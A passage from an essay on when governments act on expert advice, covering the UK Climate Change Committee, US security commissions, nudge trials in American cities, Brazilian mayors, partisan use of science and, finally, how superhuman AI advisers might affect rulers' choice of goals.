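Governments of both main parties have followed the Committee on almost every headline number, with only small exceptions. According to CCCEP's *How influential is the UK's Committee on Climate Change*, the fourth carbon budget was contested enough to need an additional review, and in 2016 Parliament ignored the advice to count international shipping. Parliament has since included international shipping and aviation from the sixth budget onward.

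It is less clear how much the budgets have changed emissions. The first period included a deep recession and the third a pandemic, both of which cut emissions independently of the Committee. A limit that Britain beat by 15 per cent may also have been too loose. But power stations account for almost half of the fall in emissions since 2008, and much of that fall came from deliberate policy. The later budgets will be far more demanding. The seventh allows an average of 107 million tonnes a year, about a quarter of what Britain emitted in 2025.

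Ministers have good reasons to accept a distant carbon budget. If they refuse, they must publish an explanation that opponents can attack straight away, while most of the burden of accepting falls on later governments. Britain must hold at least two general elections before the seventh carbon budget begins.

### Accepting the target and adopting the policies

Governments have been much less willing to take the Committee's advice on what to do now than its advice on carbon budgets. In *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026) classified the government's replies to 592 recommendations from the progress reports of 2009 to 2020 as acceptances, rejections or non-committal answers. The government had accepted 23 per cent, hardly any of them in full. CAST's briefing on the same research, *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations*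 (2025), reports that the government rejected 47 per cent of the 484 recommendations on cutting emissions and gave a non-committal answer to 31 per cent. The results were similar for the 108 recommendations on adapting to a warmer climate. In the same twelve years, Parliament legislated the first five carbon budgets, all close to the Committee's advice.

These figures measure what the government wrote, and it may have carried out some measures it rejected on paper or dropped some it accepted. Ministers also count differently. ICE, the professional body for civil engineers, reported that in 2023 the government said it was acting on 85 per cent of the Committee's priority recommendations, but mostly through commitments it had already made. Acting on existing commitments does not show that ministers acted because of the advice.

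Recommendations on cutting emissions were more than four times as likely to be accepted if they covered several sectors of the economy, and less likely if they contained a target or a deadline. The Committee therefore faces a trade-off, because departments give up very little by agreeing to a general aim with no number in it, but are much harder to hold to it. On adaptation, repeated recommendations were nearly five times as likely to succeed as new ones. This is an advantage of a permanent body, since the Kerner Commission could not repeat its advice the next year. But the Committee may also repeat the advice it thinks is close to succeeding, so the repetition may not be what persuades ministers.

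The gap was still there in 2026. According to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), the government accepted the proposed level for the seventh budget while moving too slowly on the policies needed to reach it. Britain has promised under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, to cut emissions by at least 68 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. The Committee sorted the required cuts by how well the government had planned for them:

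- credible plans cover 44 per cent
- plans with some risks cover 15 per cent
- plans with significant risks cover 19 per cent
- insufficient plans cover 4 per cent
- the government's plan does not cover the remaining 17 per cent at all

Plans that are sound or carry only some risks would together cut emissions by about 60 per cent. The government says it is committed to the 2030 target, but its October 2025 delivery plan would not meet it.

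Heat pumps warm fewer than 2 per cent of British homes. Installations in existing homes grew by 56 per cent in 2024 but by only 7 per cent in 2025, to about 52,000. The government nevertheless closed a scheme that had paid for around a third of these installations, and another that helped public buildings to stop burning gas. Its plan for the sixth carbon budget relies on rapid growth in machines and processes that remove carbon dioxide from the air. These are supposed to provide 17 per cent of the emissions cuts between 2031 and 2037, but the plan does not explain in detail how.

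Electric cars have done better, making up nearly one in four new cars sold in 2025. The government requires manufacturers to sell a rising share of them, and this rule came under pressure during 2026. In November the Climate Change Committee's *Carbon budgets, targets and progress* warned that weakening the rule would put both the climate targets and the cost of living at risk.

### Influence in Parliament

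The Committee can also influence policy indirectly, by giving members of Parliament arguments to use against ministers. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) examines how parliamentarians used its work. Members across the political spectrum cited it, often to demand more ambitious policy or to hold the government to its promises. The researchers found that the Committee acted mainly as a trusted source of information and sometimes promoted policies of its own, but found little evidence that members used its work to confer legitimacy.

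This is influence, but a study of debates cannot show how many decisions it changed. A member who already wants stronger climate policy has good reason to quote an official body that agrees. The study also covers a period when the main parties broadly supported the Act.

Some critics think the Committee has too much influence. In *The Climate Change Committee is no longer just an advisory body* (2021), Annabel Denham of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, complained that the Committee's scope had expanded enormously and that it was acting like a campaign group. The rejection of nearly half its recommendations makes it hard to believe that the Committee runs climate policy. Denham's complaint has more force against the budgets, because ministers have almost always adopted the Committee's number, which constrains future governments once it is in law. Supporters of the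 Act would reply that it was meant to constrain them.

### The dispute over repeal

The Climate Change Act passed its final Commons vote in 2008 by 463 to 3. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won the next election. *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025) criticised her announcement in detail. Many Conservatives had been proud of the law. In a debate that November, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Energy* (2025), a Labour member read out praise for the "landmark" Act from the website of Andrew Bowie, a Conservative energy spokesman, and asked whether he now wanted to scrap it, and Bowie said yes.

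Ed Miliband, who had also been the minister responsible in 2008, proposed the seventh carbon budget on 2 June 2026 at the level the Committee advised (Miliband (2026)). On 23 June the House of Lords voted by 61 to 60 to add a statement of regret, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). In the statement, which had no legal effect, the peers said that the budget would raise energy prices, drive industry abroad and require people to eat less meat. The next day the Commons approved the budget by 329 to 93. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows that all 85 Conservatives and all six Reform UK members who voted opposed it. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister later that summer, voted in favour.

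The peers complained about costs. Smeeton, in *Analysis*, a friendly briefing on the Commons debate, answers that British industry was shrinking long before the Act. The number of workers in production fell from 8.6 million in 1970 to 3.9 million in 2002. The Act therefore can't have started the decline, but energy prices may still have done damage since.

Bowie had a slot in the Commons on 2 September to propose repealing the Act, and by the next day UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (2026) listed a bill to do so. It has almost no chance while Labour holds 403 of the 650 seats. But *Zero sum game* (2026), published on 17 September by the Commons' cross-party Energy Security and Net Zero Committee, says the political consensus has broken down. The committee's members think the rise in gas prices and the cost of living turned people against the move to clean energy, even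 though dependence on fossil fuels had caused the crisis. Opponents of the Act would say that voters had noticed what climate policy was costing them. On either account, support weakened when the policy became expensive for people now alive, before the hardest carbon budgets had begun.

### Offices for future generations

The Climate Change Committee advises on one long-run problem, while Israel, Hungary and Wales created officials to speak for future people in general.

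Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up its Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. Shoham could demand information from ministries and give an opinion on bills in most areas of domestic policy, though not on defence or foreign affairs. Committees had to give him reasonable time to prepare these opinions, so in practice he could delay a bill. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, and in 2010 it abolished the commission. Members objected to the cost, and many felt the commission had too much power to interfere in their work.

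Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as its first ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He investigated complaints from the public, could call on companies and officials to stop damaging the environment, and could take part in court cases. The office lost its independence in 2012, when a new constitution took effect and the governing party, Fidesz, merged several ombudsmen into one. The advocate for future generations became a deputy with fewer powers to act alone. The merger was probably not aimed mainly at the future generations office. The government called it a simplification, while critics saw it as part of a wider effort to weaken checks on the government.

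The Welsh commissioner's powers are weaker. A 2015 law requires public bodies in Wales to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner can review how they are doing this and recommend changes, but cannot block a decision. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way of dealing with the problem. It must also publish its response.

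The best-known Welsh case is the M4 relief road, a 14-mile motorway that the Welsh government planned to build across protected wetlands south of Newport for more than £1 billion. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed it at a public inquiry, arguing that ministers were misreading the 2015 law when they traded environmental damage against economic gain. The planning inspector still recommended building the road. In June 2019 the new First Minister, Mark Drakeford, overruled the inspector and cancelled the project.

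Drakeford's own explanation casts doubt on the claim, common among Howe's supporters, that the decision proves the law works. He said that the cost alone was enough reason to refuse, and that he would have refused even if the money had been available, because he gave more weight than the inspector to the damage to the wetlands. Howe had been making both arguments in public, and the law made it easier for a politician to defend a decision against a road that many commuters wanted. But Drakeford had replaced a First Minister who favoured the scheme, so the change of leader alone may explain the result.

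The Climate Change Committee can only advise, but repealing the Act would still remove its legal basis. Its opponents object to the binding target that Parliament attached to its advice. The committee is therefore an exception to a pattern in which parliaments remove advisers who can get in their way and tolerate those who cannot. Israel fits that pattern well. Hungary fits it only partly, because Fidesz was weakening many institutions at once. Wales fits too, as its commissioner kept the office's powers through its first decade. An office for future people is in a weak position in such disputes, because the people it represents cannot vote to keep it.

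## How often governments act on advice

British ministers accepted 23 per cent of the Climate Change Committee's recommendations. Researchers have found similar shares in very different settings, from American commissions on terrorism to letters about unpaid traffic fines. These counts are a useful check on the historical cases because they include dull cases as well as the interesting ones that historians pick.

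### Why governments ask

A government may ask for advice to learn what to do or to avoid blame. A commission of inquiry after a public crisis can establish what went wrong, but also which minister was responsible. In *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan modelled British data and found that short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity strongly influenced whether politicians appointed an inquiry.

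*Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance* (2026) reports that Chilean governments between 1990 and 2022 appointed more expert commissions when many people disapproved of the president and when damaging events were frequent, but fewer when those events were severe or long-lasting. The proposed explanation is that experts can take some of the blame, but a government that gives them authority also takes a risk. The staff director of two American commissions likewise told Tama that setting one up was unpredictable.

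Appointing an inquiry to avoid blame does not make its advice worse. The minister may still receive a good report and find it hard to ignore. But a minister who only wanted the subject out of the news gets most of the benefit before the report arrives, and so has little reason to act on it.

### Commissions after a crisis

The best count of what happens to commissions' advice covers all 51 commissions that reported on American national security between 1981 and 2006. In *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), Tama tested whether a commission had more influence if it followed a crisis, was created by the executive branch rather than Congress, or had a narrow mandate. The book's last chapter, *Implications and the Effort to End the Iraq War* (2011), reports that the statistics supported all three ideas.

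Tama also tested a rival idea, that commissions with more expertise have more influence. The last chapter's summary of the results lists the crisis, the executive branch and the narrow mandate, but not expertise. This suggests that expertise mattered less, but does not prove that it had no effect.

The usual figures for how much advice governments adopt are second-hand. McDowall's *Learning from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission* reports that about half of the recommendations were implemented from the most successful commissions Tama studied, which the executive branch created in response to a crisis. About 31 per cent were fully adopted from commissions without a crisis. The crisis may not explain the whole difference, because the first group also had the advantage of a president or department that had asked for the advice. The two figures may also use different standards, since a government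 can implement a recommendation without adopting all of it.

A crisis can lead a government to act on advice it had largely ignored. In January 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that a direct attack on American soil was likely within 25 years. George W. Bush's new administration largely ignored the report. After the attacks of 11 September, Senator Joseph Lieberman called Hart and Rudman to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. In November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which combined 22 organisations and 180,000 employees. The report was the same, so the quality of the advice cannot explain the change. Some of the change was ordinary learning, though, because the attacks had shown that the warning was right.

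When a government adopts advice, that does not show that the advice persuaded its leader. In 1983 Ronald Reagan used a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, to win congressional support for the MX, a nuclear missile that had met bitter opposition. The commission influenced policy by changing votes in Congress, but Reagan already supported the missile. Presidents may do better than Congress at getting commissions' advice adopted partly because they tend to appoint commissions when they already want to act.

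Estimates of how often governments act on advice also depend on what one counts. Tama treats the 9/11 Commission as a success because Congress created a director of national intelligence in 2004, which the commission had proposed and Bush had at first opposed. Lupo treats it as a "flak-catcher", a body that calms the public while little changes. When the commissioners graded the government's progress in late 2005, they gave it five Fs and twelve Ds, and the highest grade was a single A minus. Both views have some merit, since Congress enacted the most prominent proposal but the government neglected many others. A simple percentage of proposals adopted gives the creation of a new intelligence chief the same weight as a minor change in procedure.

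Estimates of how often governments act on advice can also depend on when the counting stops. In 2006 Bush rejected the main proposals of the Iraq Study Group, a bipartisan panel that recommended a gradual withdrawal of American troops. Barack Obama took them up as a senator and followed them as president. A researcher who stopped counting in 2008 would have recorded the proposals as not followed.

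### Seventy-three trials in American cities

Governments often have good reasons to refuse a commission's proposals, such as their expense or unpopularity. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) studied advice that officials had almost no reason to refuse. Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation, helped 30 American cities test "nudges", which were small changes to a letter or email, such as plainer wording, meant to get more people to pay a bill or turn up for a police recruitment exam. In each trial, the city sent the nudge to a random group of residents and compared them with others who got a different message or none. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15 per cent.

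The cities were well placed to use these results because their own staff had helped design the nudges, lawyers had dealt with any objections before the trials, and the changes were cheap. From March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year asking each department whether it had used the nudge after its trial ended. They got answers for all 73 trials, and the cities had adopted the nudge in 20 of them, or 27 per cent.

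The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a nudge. They adopted 25 per cent of the nudges that had no effect or a harmful one, 25 per cent of those with a positive but not statistically significant result, and 30 per cent of those with a statistically significant benefit. They adopted 17 per cent of the third of nudges with the smallest effects and 38 per cent of the third with the largest, but with so few trials that gap could be chance.

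The best predictor of whether a city adopted a nudge was whether it had been sending a similar message before the trial. In 21 trials the city changed an existing letter or email, and it adopted the nudge in 14 of them, or 67 per cent. In the other 52 it introduced a new message for the trial, and it adopted 6, or 12 per cent. When cities did not adopt a new message, they stopped sending anything. Two of the messages they dropped had improved results by more than 20 percentage points.

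DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap in adoption between existing and new messages to organisational inertia. Changing the wording of an existing letter is easy because it already has staff and a place in the yearly routine, whereas a new letter requires an official to take on an extra task every year. The gap was almost the same for emails, so postage costs do not explain it. It also remained when they compared trials within the same city, so it does not arise because well-run cities both send more letters and learn more from trials. They could not rule out every hidden difference, since nobody had randomly assigned trials to existing or new messages.

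When asked what would help them adopt successful nudges, officials ranked priority from decision-makers first, ahead of more money and staff. They rated stronger evidence and reminders as least helpful. One official wrote that evaluation was an "extra" on top of people's regular jobs, so people dropped it unless a manager expected it.

The researchers asked 118 people, mostly academics and staff of nudge organisations, to predict the results. Their average guess for the overall adoption rate, 32 per cent, was close. But they expected an existing message to raise adoption by 11 percentage points, when the real difference was 55. If every city had adopted every nudge that helped, the average gain would have been 2.7 percentage points, but it was only 0.9.

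### Rates from other settings

The table sets the cities beside other counts, most of which DellaVigna and colleagues collected.

| Who decided | Advice | What counted as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US city departments | 73 tested nudges | The city used it after the trial | 27% |
| US government | Recommendations of security commissions without a crisis | Full adoption | About 31% |
| British government | 592 recommendations from the Climate Change Committee | Acceptance in a written reply, mostly in part | 23% |
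| Organisations with US development grants | 41 tested projects | Reached over a million people | 24% |
| Chinese ministries and commissions | 633 policies tried in some regions | National roll-out | 54% |
| Indian textile plants | 38 management practices | Still in use nine years later | 46% |
| Pakistani football makers | A more efficient production method | Made over 1,000 balls with it | 14% |

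Several of the rates are close to a quarter, probably by coincidence. It is much easier for a minister to reply in writing than for a charity to reach a million people. The denominators differ too, because advisers decide how many recommendations to make. A committee that split each proposal into three easy steps would raise its rate even if the government did nothing differently.

DellaVigna and colleagues point out that Chinese officials chose which places would try a policy and that local politicians made extra efforts during the trial. The trials therefore probably made policies look better than they were. A ministry that adopts half of what it tests learns little if the tests are biased towards success, so the high Chinese figure does not mean that Chinese ministries were better at following evidence.

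The development projects fit the finding about inertia. Projects that used an existing distribution network were about three times as likely to spread widely as those that had to build one, though they may also have been cheaper.

### What Brazilian mayors did with research

A government that follows advice might have done the same thing without it, so the rate of adoption doesn't show the advice's effect. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) measured that effect directly in an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors. Mayors suit the question well because they are directly elected and have considerable personal control over local policy.

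The researchers randomly chose 881 of the mayors attending a convention in Brasília in late 2016 and invited them to a 45-minute session on increasing tax revenue. A local instructor described trials in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had worked, gave the size of the effects and showed a sample letter. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the towns to ask whether they sent reminders.

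In the comparison group, 32 per cent of towns adopted the recommended policy. Attending the session raised that figure by about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 21 points. These figures come from officials' answers, not tax records, but tax staff reported about the same effect as mayors and had less reason to please the researchers.

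This is good evidence that telling a leader about research can change policy, but weaker evidence that the research findings caused the change. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters existed, and that a plain recommendation might have worked as well. A trusted municipal association and famous universities also backed the session. Reminder letters are cheap, easy to send and not politically sensitive, so the result is weak evidence of how leaders would respond to research on costly or divisive policies.

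### Why both results can be true

The strength of the evidence hardly affected what the American cities did, while hearing about evidence changed what Brazilian towns did. The two experiments tested different things. DellaVigna and colleagues compared strong evidence with weak evidence among departments that had all received their results. Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who had heard about a policy that worked with mayors who had not. An official might well respond to news that a letter works without caring much whether it raises payments by 5 per cent or 15.

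The effects are also closer in size than they look. About 68 per cent of the Brazilian comparison towns sent no reminders, so a 10-point rise means that roughly one in seven of the mayors who had something new to adopt did so because of the session. The American cities kept about one in eight of their new messages. The comparison is rough, but in both countries most governments without an existing routine did not start one, even when good evidence supported the policy.

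DellaVigna and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the Brazilian data. They estimated that, among towns that already sent a letter, the session persuaded about 42 per cent to improve its wording, while among other towns it persuaded about 3 per cent to take up either change. The first figure has a standard error of 21 percentage points, and a different model fits the data about as well, so they present this as a reasonable interpretation, not as proof.

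In the American data, when a city was already sending a letter, it adopted 90 per cent of the nudges with a significant benefit and 45 per cent of the rest. Evidence therefore seems to matter a good deal once an organisation has a way to use it. There are only 21 such trials, but if the pattern is real, officials chose between wordings on the basis of results and dropped new letters for reasons unrelated to results.

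Who received the advice may also have mattered. The Brazilian researchers spoke to the mayor, who could tell the tax office to start sending letters. The American trials ran through departments, whose staff said those above them had not made the work a priority. Neither experiment tested whether the recipient mattered, and the American cities' leaders often saw the results too.

### Which research each party cites

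Politicians in the United States get much of their evidence through congressional committees and think tanks, both of which cite research selectively. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, traced the scientific papers cited in about 49,000 committee documents and 191,000 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning.

The share of policy documents citing any science rose from under 20 per cent in 1995 to over 35 per cent in 2020. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees, and left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as right-leaning ones. The party difference also appeared within individual committees. When control of a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, it produced on average 196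 more citations in the next two-year term.

The two parties also cited mostly different papers, with only 5 to 6 per cent appearing in documents from both. Some separation is inevitable, because many papers are cited only once. To account for this, Furnas and colleagues shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number for each party and each paper the same. They found that 12 to 13 per cent of papers would have been shared if party made no difference.

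Part of the remaining gap could arise because the parties work on different subjects. To check, the researchers matched documents with nearly identical titles and found about as little overlap in the papers they cited. In one pair, on the minimum wage, the left-leaning Urban Institute cited several papers on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited almost only papers on jobs and labour supply. Of the 62 papers cited between them, one appeared in both documents.

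The two think tanks could reach different conclusions without misreporting anything. People look for research on the effects they care about most, whether those are poor families' incomes or job losses. Choosing which effects to study is partly a judgment about what matters, but a reader of either document would see only evidence. Song Jian's estimate of China's ideal population similarly depended on an unstated judgment about diet.

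A politician who relies on a friendly think tank may get accurate advice that never tests the politician's priorities. Furnas and colleagues note that staff often move between think tanks, party organisations and government, and that think tanks give politicians information and help set their agendas. Partisan think tanks inform politicians about the arguments for one side, and more or better researchers would probably strengthen those arguments without broadening them. This applies only to partisan think tanks, because the study left out centrist and nonpartisan ones.

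Citations are an imperfect measure of how much advice influences decisions. Staff may add them to support a decision already made, and a politician may learn from research without citing it. Scientists also lean Democratic, so they may study more questions that interest Democrats. Trust seems to be part of the reason the parties differ in how they cite research. In a survey of about 3,500 congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and other political professionals, 96 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge.

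Both parties do cite a smaller body of research. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that these papers were older on average and that other scientists cited them much more. They were common on taxes, markets and the cost of health care, but rare on environmental governance, inequality, race and gender, which are among the subjects where the parties' values differ most.

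Think tanks have some incentive to cite research that both sides use. Documents that did so received about 37 per cent more citations from other policy documents, or 65 per cent more if they came from right-leaning think tanks. Furnas and Wang do not claim that citing shared research caused this, and better documents may simply draw on better-known papers.

### Power and the weight of advice

Machiavelli thought that whether advice helped depended on the prince. Psychologists have tested a version of this by asking people to estimate something, showing them another person's estimate and letting them revise their own. The weight of the advice is

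*w* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A person who ignores the advice has a weight of 0, one who adopts it completely has a weight of 1, and one who moves halfway toward it has a weight of 0.5.

Kelly See and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, found across four studies that people with more power took less advice, partly because they were more confident in their own judgment. The researchers manipulated power in two of the studies, and in one the more powerful participants gave less accurate answers. But volunteers who briefly feel powerful are a poor substitute for heads of government, who have more reason to care about the answer and more people eager to tell them their first guess was right.

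In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues collected similar data from 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors. The officials estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They could then bid for the results of a real study, using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they bid tickets worth about $36, which suggests that they wanted the information. After seeing the result, they estimated again.

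The average weight on the study was about 0.37 in the first round, but individuals varied enormously:

- 28 per cent did not change their estimate at all
- 43 per cent moved part of the way towards the study
- 13 per cent moved past it
- 15 per cent moved away from it

Some of this variation is an artefact of the answer scale, whose fairly coarse steps hid small changes and exaggerated others. The experiment also had no comparison group of ordinary citizens, so it cannot show whether power made these officials less willing to listen.

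It does give some indirect evidence on whether power makes leaders ignore advice. If it does, politically secure mayors should have given the research less weight. Mayors who had won by large margins did not, and neither did those barred by term limits from running again. Older mayors changed their estimates less, while mayors with degrees and left-wing mayors changed theirs more. These comparisons are exploratory, and even a politically secure mayor of a small town has only modest power.

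The officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, as they should, but the difference was smaller than a simple statistical model implies. In that model, the ratio of the weight on a study to the weight on prior beliefs, *w*/(1 − *w*), should rise in proportion to the number of people in the study. A Colombian study had 10.9 times as many participants as a Jamaican one, but the officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as high. They may have trusted the large study too little or the small one too much. On average, they showed no sign of favouring results that confirmed their beliefs. That is encouraging, although few mayors have much at stake politically in an estimate of children's test scores.

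### No rate for advice about ends

Almost all of this evidence concerns advice on how to reach goals that governments already had. The American cities wanted people to pay their fines, and the Brazilian mayors wanted more tax revenue. The security commissions mostly advised on how to protect the country. A few, like the Iraq Study Group, asked a president to give up a policy he was committed to, but nobody has counted such recommendations separately.

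Advice about which goals to pursue would be difficult to count. Leaders seldom receive it formally, and counting only written recommendations would miss what advisers said in private or held back. The commissions on obscenity, embryos and other moral questions did put their advice in writing, but there were too few to calculate a rate, and they are well known partly because of how they ended.

The 27 per cent figure from the American cities is no substitute, and it could be either too low or too high. It could be too low because inertia was the main obstacle in the cities, where someone had to keep sending a new letter every year. Inertia matters much less when a leader can settle a question with one decision, as Truman did with the hydrogen bomb. The figure could be too high because moral advice can require a leader to admit to voters that a goal was wrong, which no city official had to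 do about collecting fines.

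## What superhuman AI advisers would change

AI advisers better than any human expert would probably give rulers much cheaper and more accurate advice on how to achieve their goals. Researchers disagree about whether such advisers would also lead rulers to choose better goals.

### Two forecasts

In Forethought's essay on moral convergence, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill expect AI to reason about ethics better than any person can, and to show people what they would believe after far more reflection than a human life allows. But they think few people want to know. Someone can want to help the poor without wanting to do whatever is best, and would keep helping the poor even after learning that something else mattered more. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de re*, as opposed to *de dicto*, which means wanting whatever turns out to be best. A ruler with only *de re* motives has no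 reason to ask an adviser whether those motives are the right ones.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone buying their partner a birthday present, who may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection they would no longer think a partner's interests deserved special weight. Few people would change their plans because of that suspicion. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason to expect superintelligent advice alone to change this attitude.

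Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, was more hopeful in a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He argued that leaders would trust AI advisers that their own allies had built or checked, and would listen to them because leaders need policies that work and can lose their positions if they fail. If the public could consult an equally trustworthy AI, a leader who ignored its advice would also look much worse when things went wrong. Shulman's best guess was that AI would greatly improve people's understanding of the world, though he thought it would probably leave things either much better or much worse than today.

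The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because nearly all of Shulman's examples concern means rather than ends. They differ mainly on how many moral views depend on factual mistakes. Shulman points out that men once defended keeping women out of professions by claiming that women did not want to enter them, which would have made the ban pointless. He expects better evidence to undermine many present-day views in the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some moral disagreement rests on factual mistakes, but they think people who start from different values could reflect without making any factual errors and still reach very different conclusions.

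The history of eugenics gives each side some support, since better geneticists corrected the movement's figures but mostly shared its aim.

### Asking an AI

An AI adviser can answer a ruler in minutes, whereas Charles V had to summon theologians to Valladolid and an American president had to wait a year or more for a commission to report. It can also answer in private, so a ruler can ask an embarrassing question without starting a rumour. Leaders will surely ask for more advice as a result, and some already do.

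Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of its cabinet in January 2026 and also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, a virtual assistant, and said it would take over decisions on public contracts to keep them free of corruption.

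These announcements describe what the systems are for, so they are not evidence that any government changed a decision. The Emirati system is supposed to analyse proposals and give technical advice, and Diella is supposed to make procurement honest, which Rama had already promised. Kristersson's habit of asking for the opposite view comes closest to inviting advice about which goals to pursue, although a politician can just as easily do this to prepare for a debate.

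Making advice easier to get may not do much for advice about which goals to pursue, because asking whether a goal is right was never hard. Kings had confessors close at hand. Much of the most important moral advice also came unasked, as when the friar Montesinos preached against the encomenderos. Whether an AI adviser raises moral objections unasked depends on how its developers train it and what its user has told it to do, so a ruler who finds the objections tiresome could probably turn them off.

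### Why a like-minded adviser can be useful

Forethought observes that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a perfectly rational leader might do the same, so this choice isn't necessarily a sign of a closed mind. His argument does not assume that biased advice is easier to get or more pleasant to hear.

In an invented example, a ruler thinks a policy has a 0.6 chance of being good. The ruler likes policies of this kind and will go ahead unless that chance falls below 0.2. Two advisers have studied the policy. The neutral one advises against 80 per cent of bad policies and 20 per cent of good ones. The like-minded one shares the ruler's enthusiasm, so he advises against only 50 per cent of bad policies and 2 per cent of good ones.

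If the neutral adviser says no, the chance that the policy is good becomes

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 = 0.27.

The ruler goes ahead anyway. If the like-minded adviser says no, the chance becomes

(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.012 / 0.212 = 0.06.

The ruler stops when an enthusiast objects, because enthusiasts rarely object and their objections are therefore much stronger evidence that something is wrong. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied this reasoning to foreign policy, where an unexpected warning from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a danger when the same warning from a neutral adviser would not.

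The ruler is right to ignore the neutral adviser. Because the ruler gains 4 points from a good policy and loses only 1 from a bad one, it makes sense to act even when the chance that a policy is good is as low as 0.2. With no advice, the ruler always acts and expects 2.0 points. Always obeying the neutral adviser would lower this to 1.84, because he blocks too many good policies, while always obeying the like-minded adviser would raise it to 2.15.

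A sufficiently accurate AI would change this result. If a neutral adviser judged both good and bad policies correctly more than about 86 per cent of the time, its advice against a policy would lower the chance that the policy was good to below 0.2, and the ruler would drop it. At 99 per cent accuracy, following the neutral adviser would be worth 2.37 points, more than following the enthusiast. Rulers who knew their adviser was this accurate could learn facts from it without sharing its leanings.

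None of this helps a ruler much in choosing goals. In the example, "good" means good by the ruler's own values, and the 0.2 threshold comes from how the ruler weighs gains against losses. Suppose a bad policy would also ruin a neighbouring people, whom the ruler ignores, and a moral adviser thinks this makes the loss 16 points instead of 1. The threshold should then be 16 / (16 + 4), or 0.8, and the ruler should not act at a probability of 0.6. More evidence about whether the policy will work does not address this objection. The like-minded adviser will not raise it, because he uses the same weights as the ruler.

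An unexpected moral objection from a close ally might still make a ruler reconsider. But it counts as evidence only if the ruler believes that moral questions have right answers and that the ally is good at finding them. A ruler can check an adviser's predictions about harvests or elections against what happened, but has no comparable way to check the adviser's judgments about justice.

Psychologists have found that whom people trust depends partly on whether they can check the advice they get. According to *Psychology of advisor choice*, Pescetelli and Yeung compared advisers who were equally accurate but differed in how often they agreed with the person they advised. When people did not learn the right answers, the advisers who usually agreed with them had more influence, perhaps because people treated agreement as a sign of accuracy. In related experiments, most people who got feedback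 chose accurate advisers over agreeable ones, while the choices of people who got no feedback varied widely. A leader choosing between AI advisers gets plenty of feedback on economic forecasts but almost none on moral judgments. Competition between AI companies could therefore make advisers steadily more accurate about how to achieve a goal, but more likely to agree with the leader about which goals to pursue.

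### Learning and persuading

Leaders also use advisers to convince others. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, extended Calvert's idea to a leader who needs parliament's approval. In their model, a project has an uncertain benefit, which on the simplest scale lies between −1 and 1. The leader, the adviser and the median member of parliament each add their own leaning to this benefit and support the project if the total is positive, but only the adviser knows the benefit.

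Suppose the leader's leaning is 0.4 and the median member of parliament's is −0.4. The leader would learn the most from an adviser whose leaning is also 0.4, because he would say yes exactly when she would want him to. His yes means that the benefit is between −0.4 and 1, or 0.3 on average, and parliament refuses because it needs an average of at least 0.4. An adviser whose leaning is 0.2 says yes less often, but his yes implies an average benefit of 0.4, which is just enough. With this adviser, the project's expected value to the leader is 0.48, only slightly less than the 0.49 she would get if she could use the like-minded adviser and ignore parliament.

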